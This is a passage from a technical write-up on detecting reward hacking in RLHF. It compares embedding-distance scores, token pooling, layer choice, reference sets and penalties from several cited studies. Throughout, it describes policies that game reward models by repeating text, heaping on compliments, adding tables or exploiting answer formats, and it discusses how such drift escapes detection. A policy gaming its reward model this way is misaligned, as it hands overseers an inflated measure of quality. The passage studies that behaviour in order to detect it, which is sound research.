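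Averaging also makes the distance depend on response length. If B is the variance between responses along some direction and W is the variance between tokens within a response, the mean of T independent tokens has variance B + W/T. If B = 1, W = 50 and every reference response has 100 tokens, the reference means have variance 1.5. The mean of a 25-token response has variance 3, so its expected squared distance is twice that of a reference response. For a 500-token response, the variance is 1.1 and the expected squared distance is 27% lower than for a reference response. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true effect will differ in size. But a policy that has learned to write too much could look more typical than the reference responses, which a developer can check for by plotting distance against length.

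### Evidence on pooling

The tests that compare pooling rules mostly measure how well a vector predicts something, not how well it detects unfamiliar text. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) comes close to reward modelling, because it computes a reward from a language model's internal vectors and uses it to select safe responses by best-of-N. On Salad-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe responses by one of two measures was 35.2% without selection. Selection with the last token reduced it to 17.7%, while an average over tokens raised it to 43.4%. Across four benchmarks and both measures, the last token did better in seven of eight comparisons. The suggested reason is that the average includes too much irrelevant information.

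*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its method looks for the step where an AI agent made the mistake that caused a task to fail. On one dataset, the basic score found the right step 39.2% of the time with the mean over a step's tokens and 29.1% with the last token. The paper's explanation is that the last token mostly reflects what comes next. This makes sense for a language model in the middle of a task, where another step follows, but a reward model doesn't predict a next token, and training has shaped its last token's vector to summarise quality.

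Another option is max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that this preserves signals that appear in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers. In its tests on company-related text, the last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

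Some reward models use several rules for combining token vectors. *AdaJudge* (2026) computes separate scores from the last token, the mean and a learned weighted average, then mixes them according to the prompt. The last token is meant to capture whether reasoning ends correctly, the mean to capture style, and the weighted average to find rare anomalies. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that scores several responses in one pass, using only the last token of each. In both cases, a distance score should start from the vectors the reward model uses to compute its score, which for *AdaJudge* include the mean.

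### Separate embeddings for input and output

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of which tokens to use. They used models with an encoder that read the input and a decoder that wrote the output. They averaged the encoder's final-layer vectors to get an input embedding and the decoder's to get an output embedding, then computed a Mahalanobis distance for each.

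The summarisation model was trained on BBC news articles, and 10,000 of the training examples were used as the reference set. The table gives the AUROC for other kinds of text. The last two columns are for a simple classifier trained to distinguish the embeddings of the BBC data from those of general web text.

| New data | Input distance | Output distance | Input classifier | Output classifier |
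|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.651 | 0.944 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.799 | 0.933 | 0.959 | 0.982 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Forum conversations | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chat conversations | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The output distance detected news from other publishers much better than the input distance did. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because bad summaries look very different from the reference summaries. For example, their model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". But the input classifier separated CNN articles from BBC articles almost perfectly, so the input embedding contained the difference. The Mahalanobis distance on the inputs failed to detect this difference because it gives no special weight to the directions that distinguish the two sources.

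Ren and colleagues conclude that input scores work better for English-to-French translation. Input scores did better on eight of nine test sets with their classifier, and also on eight of nine with a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a background set. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, output scores did better on eight of the nine. The best choice of tokens can therefore depend on the formula, so a developer should test the two together.

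Every method failed on legal text. The input and output distances had AUROCs of 0.511 and 0.482, about the same as guessing, and the relative distances were worse, at 0.389 and 0.355. Legal text shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why its embeddings were close to those of the training data. A distance averaged over tokens may also miss a policy that uses ordinary words to say something unusual.

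These experiments changed the outputs only by changing the inputs. They support measuring the output separately, but they don't show how well an output score would detect drift in a policy that answers the same prompts.

### Scoring each token

Instead of averaging the vectors and then measuring one distance, a developer can measure a distance for every token and average those. Write h_t for the vector of token t, h̄ for the mean over the response, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the reference tokens. The average squared distance is then

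average of (h_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h_t − μ) = (h̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̄ − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹ S),

where S is the covariance of the tokens within the response and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance of the mean. The second measures how widely the response's tokens are scattered, which pooling discards.

In the earlier example, ten of 500 tokens lie 5 units out. If ordinary tokens have mean 0 and variance 1, the first term is only 0.01 but the second is 1.49, so the average squared distance is 1.5 instead of the usual 1. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the usual value would be 4,096, and random variation would hide an increase of 0.5. To show up in the average, odd tokens must therefore be unusual in many directions or extremely unusual in a few.

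The second term can also fall. If a policy repeats one sentence over and over, its tokens may be less scattered than those of normal text, and the average distance may drop. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Repeating more of the tokens in a prompt made the vectors in the middle layers of a small language model spread over fewer directions. Repetition is a common form of reward hacking, so an alarm should flag unusually low token scores as well as high ones.

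Using the largest token distance instead of the average would make short unusual passages stand out, but it penalises longer responses because the maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of token scores. The goal was to identify poor answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. The paper's measure is 0 if rejecting the answers with the largest distances is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 if it is as good as possible.

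Distances computed from one averaged vector per answer usually scored close to zero or below. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) had suggested this vector for decoder models, taken from the last layer and averaged over the generated tokens. Token-by-token distances did better on every dataset except SamSum, where all the methods were similar. They worked best when the reference tokens came only from good answers, which raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

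Vazhentsev and colleagues were looking for errors by the model that wrote the answers. A reward model's errors are different, since it may correctly give a low reward to a false answer that is unusual in its own feature space. In the reward model's last layer, only the last token's vector affects the reward, so the other tokens' distances are better measured in a lower layer or in the SFT model.

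Token scores can also show where a response becomes unusual. A developer reading flagged responses can highlight the tokens with the largest distances. However, each token's embedding depends on the earlier tokens, so a strange phrase can also raise the distances of the ordinary words that follow it.

### Comparing and combining layers

Intermediate layers often give better general-purpose embeddings than the last layer, which is the usual default. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. They attribute this pattern to next-token prediction, which makes the last layers specialise and the middle layers compress the text. Image models showed a similar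 pattern only if, like the language models, they predicted their input piece by piece.

A layer that performs well on such tasks may still be poor at detecting unusual text. For example, a layer that ignores spelling mistakes is useful for classification but poor at detecting a policy that has begun to make them. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones, the vectors changed most in the first few layers. A developer worried about garbled text therefore has reason to include an early layer.

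*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tests detection directly, using fine-tuned BERT-style classifiers and more than 180 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets in four languages. The last layer was rarely the best, and the best layer varied by task. The paper therefore proposes computing a distance at every layer and combining the distances without using any unfamiliar examples. A second detector checks whether a text's list of distances is unusual compared with the lists for the training data.

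One such detector, the isolation forest, counts how many random splits it takes to separate a list from the others. Another, integrated rank-weighted depth, projects the lists onto random directions and measures how close each list is to the edge of the group. The table shows the average AUROC for two distances. The cosine column uses the angle to the nearest training example.

| Layers used | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
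|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All layers, plain average of distances | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| All layers, isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| All layers, rank-weighted depth | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Averaging Mahalanobis distances over the layers was much worse than using the last layer alone. One likely reason is that distances can be much larger in some layers than in others, so a few layers dominate the average. Standardising each layer's distances first, as GNOME does for its two networks, would prevent this. The best combination used cosine distance and reduced the false-positive rate from 22% to 2%. It is easier to apply to preference data than the Mahalanobis version because it needs no class labels.

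Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the pooling rule. Token-by-token distances usually worked best in the middle layers, whereas distances from an averaged vector usually worked best in the last layer. To avoid choosing a single layer, they computed the average token distance at every layer, reduced these averages to ten principal components, and fitted a linear regression to predict answer quality. They estimated the means and covariances on one part of the data and fitted the regression on another. The split matters because a text looks closer to a reference set that includes it.

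With 200 to 500 labeled examples, the regression was nearly as good as with thousands on most datasets. The two main versions of the method added only 5% to 8% to the running time. But the layer weights were specific to the kinds of question the regression was trained on. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a version that also used the answer's probability scored 0.353 after training on similar questions but 0.122 after training on other datasets, compared with 0.277 for the answer's probability alone. Layer weights fitted to one kind of reward hacking may also work poorly on another.

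If labels are available, the choice of layer may matter less. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averages Llama 3.1 8B's vectors over each solution to a math problem and trains a linear classifier to predict whether the solution is correct. The classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer. A classifier can learn which directions are useful, but a distance score treats all directions alike, so it depends more on how prominent the useful ones are in the chosen layer.

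### Layers in preference models

Two studies of preferences in language models point to different depths. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), responses with the same preference label had more similar vectors than responses with different labels, and this gap widened with depth. In the deep layers, responses with more similar vectors also had more similar rewards. Both findings suggest using a late layer.

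*Alignment is Localized* (2025) instead points to the middle of the network. It used the distances between activations at each of 16 layers in a LASSO regression to predict how much preference training raised a response's probability. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. However, the experiment covered one pair of models and a small dataset. LASSO also tends to select one of several correlated predictors and set the coefficients of the others to zero. Distances in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the other layers may have been almost as informative.

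Neither study measured distances in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues used only the reward model's last layer for AdvPO and suggested intermediate layers as future work. Yu and colleagues have since partly addressed this by varying the layer at which their second network is trained to reproduce the reward model's features. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79% and ended at 77% with layer 2, but peaked at 84% and stayed there with layer 10, the deepest they tried.

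This favours deeper layers, but only weakly. The test used 100 problems, so each percentage point is a single problem. The second network also got deeper as the target layer did, so the gain may come from its extra capacity. The reward model is a DeBERTa encoder and the score is a prediction error, so the result doesn't show which layer is best for a Mahalanobis distance in a decoder-only model.

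A developer can also check at which layer a reward model's preference emerges. The *reward-lens* library tracks the chosen response's lead over the rejected one from layer to layer and records the depth at which the lead first reaches half its final value. Distances measured well before that point may still help detect odd text, but they are less informative about the features that determine the reward. Miao and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by measuring distance in InfoRM's bottleneck.

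For a penalty based on H or M, the last layer is the natural choice, because the weights φ apply only to that layer's vector. A large distance at a lower layer shows that the text is unusual, but not that those weights are poorly known.

### A procedure for choosing a layer

The best layer varies with the shift, the formula and the pooling rule, so it is safest to compare a few candidates on responses from the developer's own policy. The following procedure needs no human labels.

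1. Collect about 20,000 reference responses, and set aside 1,000 other prompts. For each of these prompts, generate one response with the SFT model and one with a policy that has been through a short trial run without a distance penalty. Split the 1,000 prompts into two halves.
2. Save the last token's vector and the mean over the response at eight evenly spaced layers, including the last. This gives 16 candidates, and the reference vectors take about 2.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.
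3. Fit a mean and covariance to the reference vectors for each candidate, with a small ridge. On the first half of the prompts, count how often the trained policy's response has a larger distance than the SFT response to the same prompt. Comparing responses within each prompt removes the part of the distance that would cancel in training.
4. If a gold reward model is available, also check whether the response with the larger distance is the one that the reward model overrates more. A candidate that detects drift well may do so through harmless changes in style.
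5. Keep the last token of the last layer unless another candidate is clearly better. With 500 prompts, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and the best of 16 equally good candidates could look about 3 points better by luck. Confirm the choice on the second half of the prompts.

The trial run should go on long enough for the responses to change visibly. Repeating the comparison with best-of-N winners also helps, because they may be unusual in different ways from the trial run's responses. If the last token works best for one kind of drift and a middle-layer mean for another, the developer can use the last token for the penalty and both for the alarm. The mean over all tokens is rarely worth testing, because the response mean comes from the same forward pass and leaves out the prompt tokens.

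## Choosing between the preference dataset and reference-policy samples

Most distance scores use one of two reference sets: the preference dataset or samples from the reference policy. Distance from the preference dataset measures label coverage, or whether the reward model learned from comparisons between responses similar to the one being scored. Distance from reference-policy samples measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Only label coverage is directly relevant to whether a reward is reliable. Distance from reference-policy samples is a reasonable substitute if the reward model was reliable on the reference policy's responses, and it is easier to measure because a developer can draw new samples at any time.

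Suppose an SFT model answers cooking questions in short paragraphs and occasionally adds a nutrition table. The preference dataset contains paragraphs and numbered recipes from other language models, but no nutrition tables. The table below shows four possible answers to a request for a fish soup recipe.

| Answer | Distance from preference data | Distance from reference-policy samples | Interpretation |
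|---|---|---|---|
| Short paragraph | Small | Small | The reward is probably usable |
| Numbered recipe | Small | Large | The policy has moved, but the labels cover its new style |
| Paragraph with a nutrition table | Large | Small | The reward was already doubtful before optimisation |
| Numbered recipe followed by forty compliments to the cook | Large | Large | The reward is doubtful, probably because of optimisation |

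A penalty on distance from the reference policy would discourage the numbered recipe, even though the preference labels cover it, but would not discourage the nutrition table. If the reward model overrates tables, the policy can start adding one to every answer. Each answer still resembles something the SFT model occasionally wrote, so its distance stays small. A distance computed for one response at a time does not measure how often tables appear, which is all that has changed.

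A penalty on distance from the preference dataset treats both answers correctly, but that distance is a poor way to monitor the policy. The policy could switch entirely from paragraphs to numbered recipes without being flagged.

The choice therefore depends partly on the score's purpose. AdvPO uses the preference dataset to estimate uncertainty about the reward weights, while InfoRM uses SFT responses to detect policy drift. Closeness to either set does not guarantee a sound reward. Sahoo and colleagues found the most reward hacking in their most conservative policy. They attribute this to a chain of effects that begins with lower entropy, meaning that the policy writes a narrower range of responses.

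### When the two sets coincide

If the developer samples both responses in every pair from the reference policy, on the same prompts that the policy will train on, the preference dataset and new reference-policy samples have the same distribution. Either can serve as the reference set, and new samples can supplement a small preference dataset. The distributions match less closely if the developer sampled the pairs at a different temperature or kept only pairs with a clear winner.

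The preference dataset and the reference-policy samples differ when other models wrote the response pairs, as in most public preference datasets. They partly overlap when the reference policy wrote some of the responses, as in the Tulu data.

A developer can check how well the two sets match by training a simple classifier on embeddings to tell preference-dataset responses from reference-policy responses to similar prompts. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out responses suggests that the sets are interchangeable in that embedding. Comparing average distances is a weaker test because a classifier can detect differences that the Mahalanobis distance misses, as it did with the CNN and BBC articles.

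Developers sometimes don't disclose a reward model's preference dataset, so users can't measure label coverage directly. They can use reference-policy samples, but the score then measures movement instead of label coverage. They can also collect a few hundred labeled pairs of their own, find the kinds of response that the reward model ranks accurately, and use more responses of those kinds as the reference set. This bases the reference set on measured accuracy instead of a guess about the training data.

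### Caution: predicting a reward model's features

Yu and colleagues use reference-policy samples as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. They call their method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique in reinforcement learning. A curious agent trains a network to predict features of its surroundings and seeks out places where the predictions are poor, since those places are probably new to it. Caution uses the same kind of prediction error to avoid novelty. It works as follows:

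1. Freeze the reward model, here OpenAssistant's version of DeBERTa, and take the hidden state T(x, y) from its tenth layer as the target.
2. Have the policy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, write responses to the training problems in GSM8K. This requires prompts but no human labels.
3. Train a second network, the predictor P, to minimise the average of ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖² on up to 5,000 of these examples. The best versions have simpler layers than the reward model.
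4. For each of the N candidates in best-of-N selection, compute the error u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
5. Standardise the rewards and the errors on a separate set of responses, and select the candidate with the highest r(x, y) − λu(x, y).

The predictor's error depends on a reference set, as a Mahalanobis distance does, but the predictor's weights store that set instead of a mean and covariance. The extra passes through the predictor and the first ten layers of the reward model take about as much compute as the reward itself.

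The columns below give the accuracy of the three ways of selecting a response with N = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two columns also test it on prompts from outside its training dataset. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
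| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, adding the reward to the penalty improved results by less than one percentage point over the penalty alone, and on the other two benchmarks it made selection worse. Most of the benefit came from choosing a typical response, regardless of its reward.

To test whether the reward model's features mattered, Yu and colleagues replaced the target with a randomly initialised network, as is usual in random network distillation, a curiosity method. They also varied λ, which in these experiments runs from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). The table gives accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512.

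| λ | Reward model's features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Random features helped a little, but the reward model's features helped far more. The best weight on the novelty penalty was high. If the reward and penalty weights add up to 1, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward at λ = 0.8.

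The predictors that fitted their target best selected less accurate responses. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had a training error of 0.127, and the responses they selected at the largest N were 78.4% or 80.2% accurate, depending on how the predictor handled its word embeddings. Simpler predictors had errors between 0.242 and 0.281 and accuracies between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor learns to reproduce the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer separates them from typical ones. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by its training error and needs to test separately how well it detects novelty.

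### What the theory behind caution assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting where the embeddings of the policy's responses are Gaussian and both the true reward and the reward model are linear. The two rewards agree within a subspace V. The true reward does not depend on any direction outside V, but the reward model wrongly gives those directions some weight.

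Let ρ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error divided by that of the true reward, both over the policy's responses. Ordinary best-of-N then achieves a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the best possible true reward. If ρ = 1, it achieves 71% at every N. With a suitable penalty on the part of the embedding outside V, the shortfall from the best possible reward stays below a constant. The best possible reward grows roughly as √(2 log N), so the shortfall becomes a negligible fraction of it as N grows.

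The theorem does not explain why accuracy falls on GSM8K, because in the theorem's setting ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving as N grows, though more slowly than it could.

The proof also assumes a different reference set from the one in the experiments. It requires the trained predictor to match its target within V and keep its random starting weights outside V. This happens if all the training examples lie within V, where the reward model is correct, so the theorem describes a predictor trained on well-covered preference data. The policy's own samples also vary outside V. A linear predictor trained on enough of them would learn the target in every direction the policy varies, and the penalty would vanish on all of the policy's responses.

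In practice the predictor has limited capacity and training, so it learns common patterns better than rare ones. That may be why reference-policy samples still work. But they cannot be the reward model's training data, because the reward model comes from the 2023 OpenAssistant project and Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, according to LLMBase's *Meta Models*, a third-party listing. The predictor's error therefore measures how unusual a response is for Llama on GSM8K problems, and only indirectly whether human labels cover it.

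### How much of the gain is familiarity with the format?

Llama's instructions were to end with four hash signs and the numerical answer. In a case study by Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000 candidates. It lacked the hash signs, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For a problem about rodents in a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct solution with the hash signs from 976th to first. In two further examples, the overrated solution is also wrong and lacks the hash signs, while the preferred one is correct and has them.

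These examples cannot separate correctness from formatting. Yu and colleagues interpret the low novelty of the preferred solutions as familiarity with the required format. They also note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some break the format, and that the penalty alone at least filters out the ones that break it. If the grading counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, a reward model that gives higher scores to long explanations will lose accuracy just by selecting responses without the hash signs.

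Published scores for the same language model support this explanation. NVIDIA's *Model Information* gives it 77.7% on GSM8K with a single answer per problem, above the 71.5% from choosing the best of 512 by reward. On MATH-500, LLMBase lists 48.9%, while no selection method in the caution experiments exceeded 13.6% at any N. The settings differ (for example, NVIDIA's GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples), but the 35-point gap on MATH-500 suggests that the caution experiments failed to elicit or recognise many correct answers. Many MATH answers are fractions or formulas, which fit poorly with a request for a number.

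The 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard supports the same conclusion. Random guessing would score much higher, because many of the tasks are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The score could be this low if the reward model favoured answers the grader could not read, but not if it merely misjudged the reasoning.

The developer could test how much of caution's gain comes from format by discarding every candidate without the hash signs and then selecting by reward alone. If accuracy on GSM8K rose to about 80%, this one-line filter would account for most of the gain. Grading the content of each answer regardless of its format would also show how often the penalty improves the mathematics. If format explained the whole gain, caution would still be useful for detecting format errors that the developer did not anticipate, but the gain would be weaker evidence that novelty identifies wrong rewards.

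### Modelling the preference dataset's own responses

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its penalty on the preference dataset instead. It measures familiarity by probability rather than by distance in an embedding. Let q(y_t | x, y_<t) be the probability that token y_t comes next in the preference data, given the prompt x and the earlier response tokens y_<t. A token is supported if q is above a small threshold, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

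The reward model itself estimates q. Developers normally remove a language model's output layer when they turn it into a reward model. Dai and colleagues keep this layer and add the reward head beside it. They then train both by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − 0.01 · log q(y_t | x, y_<t),

averaged over the preference dataset. The extra term had almost no effect on the reward model's accuracy.

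During PPO, the penalty changes the value network, which estimates the final reward from an unfinished response. After an unsupported token, the value network's training target is −15, lower than any reward the reward model gives. If the current value is 2 and a supported next token would raise it to 2.5, that token's one-step advantage is 0.5, while an unsupported token's is −17. PPO therefore makes the supported token more likely and strongly suppresses the unsupported one. Supported tokens incur no penalty themselves, whereas a distance penalty usually lowers the reward for every response.

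Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the policy improves at every step until it is the best policy, according to the reward model, among those that use only supported tokens. This guarantee helps only if the reward model is accurate on supported responses. The idealised setting also requires unsupported tokens to have a probability of exactly zero, but language models give every token some probability. In practice, probability thresholds from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ worked well, while 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ slowed the improvement.

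One test of whether support predicts reliable rewards used responses collected throughout an ordinary PPO run, each paired with the initial policy's response to the same prompt. A gold reward model labeled the better response in each pair. The smaller reward model agreed with that label on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of those with unsupported ones. The corresponding figures were 71.6% and 62.3% in a second run, and 74.8% and 59.0% in a third.

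This is direct evidence that label coverage matters, but response length may explain part of the difference. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 500-token response has a 39% chance. Ordinary PPO pushed responses towards the length limit, so the unsupported group probably contained more long responses from late in training. Comparing responses of equal length from the same stage of training would separate these effects.

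The experiments used UltraFeedback for preference data and Alpaca 7B as the initial policy. Many different language models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so the labels cover styles that Alpaca rarely uses. The method could use this wider coverage, and its policies kept improving, as scored by the gold reward model, at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to get worse. The method's policies at those divergences resemble the numbered recipe in the earlier example, which is far from the initial policy but within the labeled data.

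In a further test, GPT-4o compared each trained policy with the initial one. The ensemble in the table takes the lowest reward from several reward models.

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, and no experiment fitted q to reference-policy samples while keeping the penalty on the value network. The gain could therefore come from the reference set, the token-level penalty, or both.

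Token probabilities also miss some kinds of reward hacking. Once a response has repeated the same compliment a few times, a language model gives the next repetition a high probability. Every token in the forty compliments might then be supported, even though the whole response is unlike anything in the dataset. A distance between whole responses is more likely to detect this. Dai and colleagues also warn that when a prompt is unlike those in the dataset, every response may fall outside the reward model's familiar range.

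### Rejected responses

A reference set for measuring label coverage should normally include both chosen and rejected responses, because the reward model was trained on both. If a new response resembles many rejected ones, its low reward is well supported. If the reference set contained only chosen responses, the same response would seem unfamiliar, and its poor quality would be mistaken for a lack of labels.

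To see the effect on the Mahalanobis distance, suppose chosen responses have a mean of 1 along some direction, rejected responses have a mean of −1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Their combined distribution has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, because the gap between the groups adds 1.

| New response | Position | Distance from chosen responses | Distance from all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
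| Typical rejected response | −1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Typical chosen response | 1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Heavily optimised response | 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Adding the rejected responses to the reference set removes the false alarm at −1. It hardly changes the distance of the response at 4, which lies well beyond the chosen responses in the direction of higher reward.

A reference set of good responses is appropriate for detecting poor answers, as in the experiments by Vazhentsev and colleagues. But a penalty based on such a set partly duplicates the reward, so it can't serve as a separate check. The training loss of Dai and colleagues averages log q over the preference dataset without distinguishing chosen from rejected responses. Including both makes sense for measuring support, since the reward model needs to recognise bad responses too.

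### Mixtures of sources

Preference datasets often combine several sources, such as general conversation, programming and safety. A single mean and covariance can describe such a mixture badly. For example, conversation might have a mean of 0 along some direction and programming a mean of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1.

If programming makes up 1% of the dataset, the combined mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.4. A typical programming answer is 7.0 standard deviations from the mean, but in a dataset of 500,000 pairs, 1% is 5,000 pairs, which may be enough to judge ordinary programming answers well. If the two sources are equally large, the combined mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1. A typical answer from either source is about 1 standard deviation from the mean, but an answer at 5 has a distance of zero even though the dataset contains almost nothing there.

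One solution is to compute a separate mean for each source, use the average covariance within the sources, and take the distance to the nearest mean. In the example, typical answers from both sources then have a distance of about zero and the answer at 5 has a distance of 5, whatever the proportions of the sources. The developer should decide whether to include a source based on its number of labeled pairs, not its share of the dataset. A source with only twenty pairs should not have its own mean, because a barely tested kind of response would then look familiar.

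Distance scores don't reflect label quality, so a source's responses still count as familiar even if its annotators chose almost at random. When Dai and colleagues added 15% label noise to the reward models' training data, every method they tested, including their own, ended with a lower gold reward. A developer who knows that one source has unreliable labels should leave it out of the reference set, even if the reward model trained on it.

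### Matching chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text that surrounds the messages in a conversation, such as the markers for the user's turn, the assistant's turn and the end of a response. Public preference datasets use many templates, so the developer has to convert the reference examples and the new responses to the template used to train the reward model, or the distances will reflect differences between templates.

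Even a small template mismatch between the reference set and the scored responses can dominate the distance. Every reference example has the same template, so the embeddings vary little along the direction that a template change affects. If the variance along that direction is 0.01, a shift of 1 unit adds 100 to every squared distance. With InfoRM's 128 coordinates, that would be enough to flag nearly every response. A test on mismatched data could also produce an excellent AUROC that reflects the mismatch rather than the responses.

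System prompts, blank lines and truncation can cause the same problem. A simple check is to pass a few hundred reference examples through the code that will score new responses and confirm that their embeddings match the stored ones, apart from rounding errors.

If the reference samples and the new responses were both prompted with instructions about the answer's format, as in the caution experiments, the score will penalise responses that disobey those instructions, which is useful if the format matters. If only the new responses were prompted with them, the score will instead penalise responses that obey.

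### Adding a background reference set

A response can be far from the reference set because of variation that is common in all text. Ren and colleagues reduce this effect with a second, broader reference set, called the background. Their relative Mahalanobis distance is

D²(e) − D₀²(e),

where D uses the mean and covariance of the familiar data and D₀ uses those of the background. For Gaussian distributions, the squared distance equals −2 times the log of the probability density, plus a constant. The relative distance therefore measures how much better the background explains the embedding than the familiar data do. It can be negative.

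The background for the summarisation model trained on BBC articles was fitted to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages. Measuring the input distance relative to this background raised its AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 0.799 to 0.930 on news from 38 publishers. The AUROC of the output distance rose from 0.944 to 0.958 and from 0.933 to 0.962 on the same two sets. In translation, the relative distance beat the plain one on eight of nine test sets, for both inputs and outputs.

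The exception was legal text, which had smaller relative distances than text from the training domain. This counts as a failure under AUROC, but the model translated legal text better than anything else, with an average quality score of 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for held-out text from the training domain. The small distance was therefore a better guide to reliability than the name of the dataset. The same problem can arise with reward models, because responses from a new source may be no harder to judge than those from the old one.

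When Ren and colleagues replaced the translation background, a web collection called ParaCrawl, with sentences from C4, most results changed by only a few hundredths. The largest change was again on legal text, where the AUROC of the input distance fell from 0.389 to 0.269.

The relative distance was much better at telling datasets apart than at finding bad outputs within one dataset. People rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Over all four, the output distance had a rank correlation of 0.385 with poor quality, but within the BBC summaries the correlation was only 0.053. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own summary a lower probability, had a correlation of 0.256 within the BBC summaries. Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores gave a correlation of 0.415 over all four datasets. These results suggest that a relative distance may not help much in identifying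 which of several ordinary responses to a prompt has a wrong reward.

Relative distances also have a weakness that matters for reward hacking. Suppose the data have two coordinates and all the means are zero. The familiar data have a variance of 1 along both coordinates, while the background has a variance of 1 along the first and 9 along the second.

| New response | Squared distance from familiar data | Squared distance from background | Relative distance |
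|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (9, 0) | 81 | 81 | 0 |

The response at (0, 3) is unusual for the familiar data but ordinary for the background, so it scores high. The response at (9, 0) is extremely unusual for both, but its score is zero. A recipe with forty compliments might be such a case, since it resembles neither the preference data nor ordinary web pages.

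Using reference-policy samples as the background for the preference dataset would create the same problem. In the fish soup example, the short paragraph is close to both sets and the recipe with compliments is far from both, so both responses could have relative distances near zero. The nutrition table would have a large relative distance because it is far from the preference dataset but close to the reference-policy samples. The relative distance is therefore useful for finding responses that the policy already writes but nobody has labeled. For a penalty or an alarm, the developer should keep the two distances separate.

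## Comparing with the whole set, similar prompts or the same prompt

A developer can compare a new response with the whole reference set, with the examples whose prompts are similar, or with other responses to the same prompt. Most distance scores use the whole set, which requires only one mean and one covariance matrix. But embeddings usually vary far more between prompts than among responses to the same prompt, so distance from the overall mean depends largely on the topic. As a result, even a response-level score can miss policy drift.

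### How variation between prompts hides drift

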